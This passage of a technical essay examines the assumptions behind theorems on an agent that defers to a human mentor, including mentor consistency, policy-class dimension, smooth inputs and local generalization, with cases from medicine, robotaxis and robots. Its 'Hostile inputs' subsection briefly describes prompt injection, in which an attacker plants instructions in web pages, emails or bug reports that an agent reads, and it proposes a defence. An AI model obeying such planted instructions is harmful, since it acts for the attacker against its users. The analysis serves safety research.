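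The consultants also differed in how well a model could reproduce their own ratings, with scores ranging from 0.50 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Sixty examples are very few for five categories, so the low scores don't prove that the consultants were erratic. But Sylolypavan and colleagues found that a majority vote among all eleven consultants worked less well than using only those whose ratings a model could learn. That suggests choosing mentors partly for their consistency, although a consistent mentor can keep making the same mistake.

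A tidier remedy within the theory is to include the mentor's identity in the description of the situation. Dr Novak may treat a given patient consistently even if doctors at the same hospital differ. This requires a richer policy class. If each mentor's rule comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, the combined class for $m$ mentors has dimension $md$, because the learner can infer nothing about one mentor's rule from another's answers without assuming a connection between them.

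With about 70 remote assistants on a Waymo shift, $d=10$ would give a dimension of 700. Some of their answers, such as whether a signal is flashing, should be the same whoever gives them. Others, such as whether to wait behind a parked van or go around it, can depend on personal habit. An operator could find out how much they do by sending the same recorded scene to several workers, and to one of them again a few weeks later, as the medical studies did.

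### Information the agent doesn't have

A mentor can follow a fixed rule and still look erratic to the agent. Suppose a doctor always reduces a blood thinner when a patient's gums are bleeding, but nobody records the bleeding. The agent then sees identical records with different doses. If 30% of the patients with such records have bleeding gums, the best rule based on the record alone is wrong for 30% of them.

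This is more dangerous than a wavering mentor. The agent has a stored query at distance zero in which the doctor gave the full dose, so it treats the next such patient as familiar and doesn't ask. Local generalization also fails, because two patients who look identical to the agent have different safe doses. Plaut and colleagues list complete observation as a limiting assumption that future work could relax.

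The pelvic fractures may be an example. For one type of fracture, the published advice is to consider surgery if the patient's pain persists or they can't get moving, neither of which shows on a scan. Experienced surgeons agreed with a reference surgeon on 66% of decisions about this type, compared with more than 96% for the types just below and just above it in severity. Pieroh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because surgeons now operate on these fractures more readily after good recent results, so the facts missing from the scans may explain only part of it.

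Some of the information a doctor uses is easy to add to a record, such as whether the patient's gums bleed, which needs only a tick-box. Fahed and colleagues mention factors that are harder to add, including the patient's history, circumstances and preferences, which doctors weigh case by case.

For coding agents, the missing fact is often what the user wants. Two users can make the same request to "clean up" a set of changes, though only one would accept losing the project's history. Such questions of consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in its AI approver. The agent can ask for the missing fact directly ("Is anyone else using this branch?") and record the answer as part of the situation.

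The assumption is one-sided, so it still holds if the agent observes more than the mentor. For example, a remote worker who sees only a robotaxi's video follows a rule based on that video, which the car also has. Without the car's other sensor data, the worker's answers may be less safe, but they are no harder to predict.

### Mentors who change over time

An agent that takes over most decisions also changes what its mentor practises. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) is the best-known evidence that this can erode skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and from then on switched it on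 or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Most of the doctors' detection rates fell, although many doctors did too few examinations for their individual rates to be reliable.

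Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Busier doctors may have hurried. The study can't rule this out because it has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls this omission important and suspects that the two groups of patients also differed in ways the study didn't measure. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, which would be expected if those high rates had been partly luck. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any decline in detection seems to have been in less dangerous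 growths.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost vanished after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. Six of the 13 doctors ended with lower rates and five with higher ones, though chance could explain many of these changes.

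The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. A mentor in the theorems is like the Polish doctors, since the agent handles most decisions and the mentor handles the rest. The Polish study is therefore more relevant, but its design is weaker. The earlier review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling after AI use.

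AI can also change a mentor's rule without reducing skill. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), physicians agreed more with one another about how to treat lung and liver cancer when they had AI assistance, although each group had only eight or nine patients. Such mentors may be easier to learn from, but their earlier answers no longer represent what they would do, and an agent that learns from them is partly learning the AI's recommendations.

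Users of coding agents change in a similar way. Anthropic's hired testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. This kind of fatigue doesn't necessarily violate the fixed-rule assumption, because the agent can count the prompts and treat the count as part of the situation. Slower changes are harder to capture. For example, experienced Claude Code users are more willing to let it run without manual approval.

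An agent can still learn a mentor's rule that changes abruptly a few times. Suppose the rule is one of 1,000 known policies, and the agent always predicts what the majority of the remaining candidates would do. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes if the mentor always answers. If the rule can change up to ten times in a million decisions, the agent has to consider every sequence of 11 policies and every set of times for the changes. That gives at most $1000^{11}\times(10^6)^{10}\approx2^{309}$ candidates, and the same argument limits the agent to 309 mistakes. It would also need to discard stored answers that predate a change. If the rule drifts a little at every decision, the number of changes grows with the horizon, and the limit on mistakes grows with it until it is useless.

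### How rich a class the guarantee can afford

The majority argument starts from a list of candidate policies, but most useful policy classes are too large to list. The theorems use two other measures of a class's richness.

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations on which the policies can produce every combination of two actions. For example, one class contains every rule of the form "reduce the dose if kidney function is below $c$", where $c$ can be any number. For a single patient, some of these rules reduce the dose and others leave it full. With two patients, no rule reduces the dose for the one with better kidney function and leaves it full for the other, so the class has VC dimension 1.

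A linear rule multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. With two measurements, each patient is a point in a plane and each rule is a straight line that separates full doses from reduced ones. Lines can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be divided in every possible way. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three, and if the points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and in general it is one more than the number of measurements.

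The Littlestone dimension is defined by a harsher game. In each round, an opponent presents a situation and the agent predicts the mentor's action. The opponent may declare the prediction wrong as long as some policy in the class fits all the answers so far. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force.

Plaut and colleagues mention cut-off rules as a simple class with infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The opponent first presents 0.5 and declares the agent's prediction wrong, whatever it is, which reveals only which half contains the cut-off. Then it does the same with the middle of that half, and so on. After ten mistakes, the agent knows the cut-off to within about a thousandth, but the opponent can force mistakes forever. Linear rules have infinite Littlestone dimension for the same reason.

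This game ends if patients arrive at random. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after $t$ answers the unresolved gap around the cut-off is about $2/t$ wide on average. The next patient has about a $2/t$ chance of falling into the gap, where the agent guesses wrong half the time, so the chance of a mistake is about $1/t$. Over a million patients, these chances add up to about 14 expected mistakes.

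Rounding also limits the number of mistakes the opponent can force. If kidney function is a whole number with 128 possible cut-offs, the opponent can force only seven, since $2^7=128$. In general, by the majority argument, a class of $N$ policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2N$, and its VC dimension is never larger than its Littlestone dimension.

So every class that fits in a computer of fixed size has finite dimension, including very large neural networks. A network with 7 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to store. There are at most $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ such networks, so the Littlestone dimension of the class is at most 112 billion. The assumption holds, but the guarantee allows up to 112 billion mistakes. Even if every decision were a mistake, an agent that made one decision per second would take about 3,500 years to reach that limit.

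The limit on added risk is no better. For situations on a line and $L=1$, it is roughly $d\,T^{-1/4}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. With $d$ at 112 billion, it falls below 100% only after about $10^{44}$ decisions. Real networks often learn from far fewer examples than they have parameters, so an agent built on one might predict its mentor quite well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

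A smaller class gives a tighter limit on mistakes but is less likely to contain the mentor's rule. Nobody can write down a class of modest size and show that it contains a surgeon's judgement, for example. If the class doesn't contain the mentor's rule, the usual bounds allow about $\sqrt T$ mistakes beyond those made by the best policy in the class. When that policy disagrees with the mentor on 1% of decisions, the agent can expect at least about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, much as it would with a mentor who wavers.

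A common compromise in machine learning is to keep a trained network fixed and learn only a linear rule on its outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the VC dimension is at most 1,001. The limit on added risk then drops below 100% after about a trillion decisions on a line, which is still far too many for a hospital. The limit also holds only if the mentor's rule is exactly linear in those outputs.

The cut-off example suggests a more promising way to weaken the assumption. The mistakes an opponent can force there get ever closer to the cut-off, where local generalization makes them ever less harmful. The interval-splitting algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses this to limit the total harm without limiting the number of mistakes. It guarantees safety on a line even against an opponent, although the class has infinite Littlestone dimension. So safety on a line doesn't always require a finite Littlestone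 dimension.

### How situations arrive

For classes with finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension, the main theorem requires smooth inputs, meaning that, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the next situation falls in any given set is at most $1/\sigma$ times that set's probability under a fixed baseline distribution $\beta$. Plaut and colleagues allow any baseline, but the requirement has an awkward consequence for deterministic worlds.

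Suppose the agent's action completely determines the next situation, $s$. Then $s$ has probability 1, and smoothness requires

$$1\le\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\beta(s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta(s)\ge\sigma$$

This applies to every situation the agent could reach. The baseline probabilities add up to at most 1, so the agent can reach at most $1/\sigma$ situations. If instead $m$ possible next situations are equally likely each time, the same argument gives a limit of $m/\sigma$.

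Software is close to the first case. Running a command twice on the same files usually gives the same result, and a project with only 30 on/off settings has about a billion possible states. The $1/\sigma$ term enters the limit on added risk just as the VC dimension does. For a million decisions on a line with $L=1$, $1/\sigma$ has to stay well below $T^{1/4}\approx32$ for the limit to be informative. An agent with fewer than 32 reachable situations could ask the mentor about each of them once.

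The assumption fits software agents that handle many short, separate jobs much better than those that work through a long session in which each step builds on the last. For example, an agent that sorts customer requests may make one decision about each, with no effect on which request comes next. If requests arrive independently from a stable mixture, that mixture can serve as the baseline, and $\sigma$ is 1, the best possible value.

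#### Hostile inputs

An attacker can place instructions in a web page, email or bug report that a software agent will read, and can try many versions until one works. No fixed baseline limits what the attacker writes, so this is the case $\sigma=0$, where only the Littlestone version of the theorem applies. Its guarantee covers any sequence of situations, including one that an attacker adapts to the agent's past behaviour. But a class broad enough to describe how a careful person responds to arbitrary text is likely to have a very large Littlestone dimension.

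An attacker can break the smoothness condition by controlling only a few inputs, because the condition has to hold at every step. If one message in a thousand is hostile, the condition fails even if the other 999 arrive as smoothly as the theorem requires. Designers can restore some of the structure by narrowing what reaches the agent, for instance by having a separate program turn each email into a form with a few fixed fields. The attacker can still choose the values in the form, but has far fewer options than in a free-form email. Lies in those fields remain a problem for the mentor as well.

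#### Noise in robots, variety in patients

Physical machines never repeat a movement exactly, so robots can satisfy the smoothness condition where software can't, though how well they satisfy it depends on the amount of noise. Suppose a robot's position in a 10-metre corridor is predictable to within one centimetre either way, and the baseline spreads positions evenly along the corridor. The robot's position is then 500 times as concentrated as the baseline, so $1/\sigma$ is 500. With two such independent coordinates it is 250,000, and with three it is 125 million. Even in one dimension, it takes about 60 billion decisions before the 500 stops mattering to the limit on added risk.

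The source of the noise also matters. Wheel slip moves the robot, so the mentor and the robot still see the same position, but sensor noise affects only the robot's reading. If a mentor who watches the robot directly always turns it at a certain point, the robot will sometimes read a position on the wrong side of that point. With readings off by up to one centimetre in the same corridor and positions evenly spread along it, this happens about 500 times in a million decisions, compared with about 14 mistakes without the sensor error. The noise that helps to satisfy the smoothness condition therefore also hides information that the mentor uses from the robot. A mentor who works from the same sensor readings as the robot avoids this conflict.

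Randomness arises most naturally in medicine. New patients differ in many ways, and yesterday's dose for one patient doesn't determine who arrives next. If the mix of patients is stable, a system that makes one decision per patient has $\sigma$ close to 1. Daily doses for the same patient are more predictable and therefore less smooth. The mix of patients also changes, and if an epidemic raises a group from 1% of the baseline to 20% of admissions, $1/\sigma$ has to be at least 20. If a laboratory introduces a test whose results fall in a range that has zero probability under the baseline, no positive $\sigma$ satisfies the smoothness condition. A broader baseline that allowed for such results would fix this, but it would make $1/\sigma$ larger on ordinary days.

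### Tasks where a small class is plausible

These conditions are easiest to satisfy when the mentor follows a written procedure. Suppose a hospital's protocol reduces the dose of a blood thinner if at least two of three values (age, weight and kidney function) are beyond their cut-offs. The agent knows this rule but not the cut-offs, each of which is one of 128 whole numbers. There are $128^3=2^{21}$ possible protocols, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 21. If the mentor always answered, the agent would make at most 21 mistakes, whichever patients came and in whatever order.

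The numbers in such a protocol come from a record and leave little to personal judgement. The pathologists also had a written rule, but they had to judge stained cells by eye to apply it. In one training case described by Bänfer and colleagues, the expert panel gave a score of 60%, but almost half the participants gave one below the 50% cut-off. A protocol is therefore a good candidate only if its inputs are measurements that two people would record in the same way.

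Software teams have similar rules. A company might sort commands into 50 types and servers into three groups, then decide for each of the 150 combinations whether an agent needs permission. There are $2^{150}$ possible policies, so the Littlestone dimension is 150, and the agent can learn the company's policy by asking once about each combination. A warehouse robot could learn right-of-way rules at marked crossings in the same way.

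If the rules are this simple, a programmer could enter them directly and the agent would have nothing to learn. Learning is useful when the form of the rule is known but its details vary from one hospital or company to the next. A human mentor is most useful when a good doctor would depart from the protocol, but a class of protocols leaves out those departures. A hospital could have the doctor mark each departure and give the reason. The agent would then learn the protocol from the unmarked answers and pass patients to the doctor whenever one of the recorded reasons applied. The guarantee would cover the protocol part, but the agent could still make a mistake when there was a reason to depart that nobody had yet recorded.

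## Whether similar situations call for similar actions

Even when the mentor's behaviour is easy to learn, the agent will sometimes predict the wrong action in a situation that looks familiar, and will then act without asking the mentor. Local generalization limits the damage, because reusing the mentor's answer from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that research in psychology and education confirms that people transfer what they learn to similar cases. But the distance between two situations, and therefore whether they count as similar, depends on how someone represents them as points in space.

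### An encoding that always works

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization might fail for an encoding that treats size as a single number. They answer that a more nuanced encoding would place the two spots far apart. In an earlier paper, they say that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding, so a suitable one only has to exist.

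Some encoding of patients satisfies the inequality whatever the world is like. Plaut and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their definition. We can add one coordinate to any encoding, equal to 0 if the mentor would give a full dose and $1/L$ if the mentor would give a reduced one. For two patients who would get the same dose, swapping the mentor's answers changes nothing, so the inequality holds. Two patients who would get different doses are at least $1/L$ apart, so $L$ times their distance is at least 1. The left side of the inequality is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the inequality holds for them too. With more actions, the extra coordinate takes the values $0, 1/L, 2/L$ and so on.

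The claim that some encoding satisfies local generalization is therefore true for every world and every mentor. The demanding assumption is the distance oracle, the assumed ability to compute how far the present situation is from stored ones. Suppose an agent could measure distances in the encoding above, and it proposes a reduced dose for a patient who should get a full one. Every stored patient with a reduced dose is at least $1/L$ away, far beyond the threshold, so the agent asks the mentor. It never acts on a wrong proposal, because it can in effect tell from the distances whether the mentor would agree.

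Plaut and colleagues prove that if every departure from the mentor's action is immediately fatal, no agent that rarely asks the mentor can reliably survive. But the extra coordinate makes local generalization hold in that world too, and an agent with the matching oracle would survive there while rarely asking. These results are consistent because the oracle gives the agent information about the mentor's answers that the agents in the proof lack.

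Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that computing distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. How close real detectors come to perfect is a separate question from whether similar situations call for similar actions.

### Fixing the encoding first

Local generalization becomes a claim about the world only if someone chooses the encoding before looking at the mentor's answers, for example by using the measurements that a machine already records. A single pair of situations can then set a minimum for $L$:

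$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\text{change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe}}{\text{distance between the situations}}$$

If swapping the mentor's answers changes that chance by ten percentage points and the situations are 0.001 apart, $L$ is at least 100. In the earlier example, with a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and 30 mistakes, $L=1$ gave an added risk of at most three percentage points. With $L=100$ the bound is 300%, which guarantees nothing. Bringing the bound back to three percentage points requires a threshold 100 times smaller, and so about 100 times as many questions on a line and 10,000 times as many in a plane. Lengthening the horizon instead would require 100 million times as many decisions on a line, because the bound there shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$.

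The mentor's rule can switch abruptly from one action to another without an abrupt change in the consequences. If the risks of a full and a reduced dose change gradually with kidney function, and the doctor always picks the safer one, the two doses must be equally safe at the point where the doctor switches, so swapping them near that point adds almost no risk.

### When different actions lead to different places

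The guarantee on reward needs the stricter version of local generalization, which limits the total variation between the places where two actions lead, even if both are safe. This has a general consequence that Plaut and colleagues do not draw, illustrated by the warehouse robot that can pass a pillar on either side. If outcomes are deterministic and the mentor's actions for two situations $s$ and $s'$ would lead from $s$ to different places, then $s$ and $s'$ must be at least $1/L$ apart, however small the difference in harm.

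Rounding the robot's position makes the assumption true but useless. If the robot records its position to the nearest millimetre and the mentor switches sides between two neighbouring positions, $L$ must be at least 1,000 per metre. For $L\varepsilon$ to be below 1, the threshold $\varepsilon$ must then be under a millimetre. A position therefore counts as familiar only if the mentor has already answered there, and the robot can't apply that answer to any other position.

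Noise in the robot's movement reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the two actions lead to places 10 cm apart on average, and the robot's actual movement varies around each with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The total variation between the two outcome distributions then falls from 1 to about 0.38. But it stays near 0.38 as $s$ and $s'$ approach the switching point from opposite sides and the distance between them goes to zero, so no finite $L$ is large enough. An optimal mentor switches where two actions are equally safe, and equally safe actions need not lead to the same place.

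#### A weaker version

The stricter assumption asks for more than a guarantee on reward needs. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the total reward from decision $t$ onwards if someone takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the mentor makes every later decision. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's situations and actions. To see why, imagine that the agent makes the first few decisions and then hands over to the mentor. Moving the handover one decision later changes who makes that decision and nothing else, and the term in brackets is the resulting loss. Moving it step by step from the start to the end turns the mentor's total reward into the agent's.

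So it would be enough to assume that $Q_t(s,\pi^m(s))-Q_t(s,\pi^m(s'))$ is at most $LT\lVert s-s'\rVert$. The factor $T$ appears because one bad action can forfeit up to $T$ units of reward. Regret is then at most $LT\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes, and this product grows no faster than the bound Plaut and colleagues prove. The warehouse robot can satisfy this version, since it delivers its load whichever side of the pillar it takes. Checking the assumption in a given domain means asking whether a mentor who took over after one action borrowed from a similar state could still do nearly as well.

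### Contact, slipping and traffic signals

Robots often cross sharp physical boundaries. A gripper moving down towards a wine glass has no effect on the glass until they touch, but may break it a few millimetres later. On a bend with a 50-metre radius and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car grips the road up to about 67 km/h and slides above that speed.

Such boundaries need not violate local generalization, because the assumption concerns only actions that the mentor takes somewhere. Suppose the mentor keeps a steady speed on this bend below 50 km/h and brakes above it. At 50 km/h both actions are safe. Just above 67 km/h keeping speed may be disastrous, but the nearest situation in which the mentor kept speed is 17 km/h away, so $L$ needs to be only about 1/17 per km/h. If the mentor keeps speed up to 66 km/h, $L$ needs to be about 1 per km/h. The required $L$ is roughly one divided by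 the mentor's safety margin, so a cautious mentor makes the assumption easier to satisfy. Such a mentor is also safer to copy.

The margin exists only if the encoding includes every variable that moves the boundary. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car starts to slide at about 50 km/h, the speed at which this mentor starts to brake. If the encoding leaves out wetness, it maps a dry bend and a wet bend at 49 km/h to the same point.

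When a traffic light changes from red to green, the right action changes completely but almost nothing else in the scene does, which leaves no usable margin between situations that call for different actions. Suppose the encoding is a camera image with about two million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and each lamp covers 20 by 20 pixels. Switching one lamp off and another on changes the image by about 0.02, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. A cloud that darkens the whole scene by 3% changes it more, by 0.03.

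A designer can fix this by giving the signal its own coordinate, with red and green far apart. This is a fair choice of encoding because the designer knows in advance that signals matter and doesn't need the mentor's answer in each case. The designer has to do the same for a road worker's gesture, a police officer's whistle and everything else that can reverse the right action. Even then, the car has to detect the value correctly, which the Waymo in Austin couldn't do for the school bus's signals.

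### When small errors grow

For steering angles and motor forces, similar situations usually do call for similar actions, but small errors can still grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a robot that learns from recordings of an expert and can't ask the expert anything afterwards. The expert's policy is smooth, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially. The paper proves that in some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors when it carries out the task than it does on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

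Like Heaven or Hell, the proof uses two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Each world has an expert whose policy stabilizes that world but not the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded data destabilizes one of the two worlds, and small errors there compound. If an error grows by 10% per step, for example, a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

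In a simulation of one such system, ordinary imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands led to larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and this eventually beat every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues built the system to be hard, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that committing to several actions at a time limits the growth of errors in benign environments. In less benign ones, the way the expert's data are collected also has to change, for instance by adding noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. Simchowitz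 and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors.

These results are consistent with the theorems of Plaut and colleagues, whose agent can ask for help when it drifts into unfamiliar situations, but they show how important asking is. They also expose a gap between the theorems, which allow only finitely many actions, and most robots, whose actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner can't match a deterministic expert exactly in that setting. If the agent steers 4.01 degrees when the mentor would steer 4.00, that counts as a mistake under the theorems, and the agent would make such mistakes at nearly every decision. To apply the theorems, a designer would have to divide steering into steps and have the mentor use the same steps.

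### Finding a number for smoothness

The agent of Plaut and colleagues can run without a value for $L$, but determining how safe it is requires one. Engineers who tune machines have faced the same problem for a decade, because one popular method cannot start without such a number.

The method, SafeOpt, searches for good settings of a machine, such as the gains of a drone's controller, while trying only settings that it considers safe. Each setting $x$ has an unknown performance $f(x)$, and a setting is safe if its performance is at least some threshold $h$. SafeOpt starts from one or more settings known to be safe. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that gives a range for $f$ at every setting. It then adds to the safe set every setting $x'$ for which some safe setting $x$ satisfies

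$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the bottom of the range at $x$, $d$ is distance, and $L$ limits how steeply performance can change. If the threshold is 3, $L$ is 2 and performance at a safe setting is at least 5, every setting within a distance of 1 is safe too. SafeOpt next tries whichever safe setting is most uncertain among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

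Besides $L$, SafeOpt needs a width for its ranges, which the theory derives from an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, this norm is a single number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the statistical model predicts. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from realistic knowledge of a machine. Some require exact values of the unknown function, and others yield only lower bounds. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretical width with a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations, which voids the safety guarantee.

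To see whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial one-variable functions, all with a norm of 10, and ran each method 10,000 times on each. A run counted as unsafe if the method tried even one unsafe setting.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
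| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe, as expected from the theory. Guessing too low made it unsafe on some functions, and a guess of twice the correct norm left it stuck at its starting point in two out of three runs. Fiedler and colleagues add that engineers can't tell what a cautious guess would be. SafeOpt has worked on robots with rules of thumb, and tests on artificial functions can't show how often it fails on real machines. But a guarantee should cover the particular function a user has, even if it is the worst of the hundred.

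Their alternative, LoSBO, drops the norm and relies on $L$ and a limit $E$ on measurement error. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, it adds every setting $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

In the example above, if the measured performance is 5 and the error is at most 0.5, the settings within 0.75 are safe. If both numbers are right, this guarantee is certain, not just probable. The statistical model is now used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad model wastes trials but can't make them unsafe.

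The zeros for LoSBO in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ by evaluating each artificial function on a fine grid, taking the steepest slope and adding 10%. Nobody can do that with a real machine without trying unsafe settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, suggests deriving $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation, and leaves it to practitioners to judge each case. Engineers can at least interpret a limit on steepness and argue about whether it is right.

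Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that $L$ and the limit on measurement error are usually unknown as well. They estimate the norm from the trials instead. Their method generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, and uses the norms of these functions to choose a bound on the real function's norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, extend the method and test it on simulated robots and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. Their safety proof assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. This replaces an unknown number with the assumption that the real function is typical of the randomly generated ones, which an engineer has little basis for checking either.

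A hospital or robot maker that wanted a value for $L$ in local generalization would face the same choice between physical reasoning and an assumption about typical cases. Estimating $L$ by experiment means trying the mentor's actions in the wrong situations, which the theory is meant to avoid.

A weaker kind of smoothness would be enough. Fiedler and colleagues note that LoSBO's proof still works if the loss of safety over a distance $d$ is at most $\varphi(d)$, where $\varphi$ is any continuous, increasing function that starts at zero. The safety proof of Plaut and colleagues would also still work, with $\varphi(\varepsilon)$ replacing $L\varepsilon$ as the loss from a mistake. If $\varphi(d)=\sqrt d$, for example, keeping that loss to 0.001 takes a threshold of 0.000001, compared with 0.001 under the original condition with $L=1$. The agent would ask many more questions but could still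 be safe. However, no such function can bound the loss across a jump, because that loss does not shrink to zero with the distance.

### Dosing insulin

Among medical tasks, automated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes fits the assumption unusually well. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes and a pump adjusts the insulin. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50. A mentor who corrects the whole difference gives

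$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{glucose}-110}{50}$$

which is 1.40 units at a reading of 180 and 1.44 at 182. If the agent reuses the first answer for the second reading, the patient ends up 2 mg/dL above the target. In general, the error in the result is as large as the difference between the readings. As long as the danger of high or low glucose rises gradually, local generalization holds with a moderate $L$.

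Pumps deliver insulin in small steps, so the dose can jump even when glucose readings barely differ. With steps of 0.05 units, two neighbouring doses lead to glucose levels 2.5 mg/dL apart, a negligible difference for safety. But if glucose varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is about 7%, even when the starting readings are almost identical. The stricter assumption therefore fails even in this favourable case, while the weaker version based on future reward holds to a good approximation.

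The encoding still needs more than the glucose reading. If a patient's glucose is 180 and they took three units of insulin ten minutes ago, it will fall a long way without more insulin, and another 1.4 units could cause a dangerous low. An agent given only the reading would treat this patient like one who had taken no insulin. But recent insulin, food and the direction glucose is moving all vary smoothly, so a few coordinates might be enough for routine corrections.

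### Allergies, interactions and cut-offs

The assumption that similar situations call for similar actions is harder to satisfy when prescribing antibiotics. Two patients can have the same age, infection and laboratory values, yet a penicillin that cures one can kill the other, who is allergic to it. If an encoding records 200 facts about each patient and measures distance as the share that differ, these two patients, who differ only in the allergy, are 0.005 apart. If the wrong prescription carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, $L$ is at least $0.05/0.005 = 10$.

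If each allergy has its own coordinate, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, the two patients are at least 1 apart, and $L=1$ is enough for them. But the agent then can't transfer answers between patients who differ in any such fact, even an irrelevant one. A latex allergy would make a patient unfamiliar to the agent even when it is choosing an antibiotic. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million combinations. A designer can leave out facts that don't matter for a particular drug, but has to know which ones those are.

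Drug interactions make it even harder to encode patients so that similar ones need similar treatment. Nitrates, which treat chest pain, and sildenafil, which treats erectile dysfunction, are each safe for many patients, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Whether the encoding needs to include a patient's sildenafil use therefore depends on which drug the doctor is considering. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 drugs, and an encoding that ignores a dangerous pair will treat a patient who can safely take a drug as similar to one who can't. For interactions that pharmacists already list, a fixed check before the agent acts would be simpler and safer than relying on the distance between encodings.

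Cut-offs in medical protocols can be harmless, as in the kidney example, but only if the doctor switches treatments where the options are equally safe. A protocol may instead put its cut-off at a round number. Suppose the reduced dose is already two percentage points safer at that number. The mentor gives the reduced dose to a patient just below the cut-off. An agent that instead copies the full dose from a patient just above it adds two percentage points of risk, however similar the two patients are.

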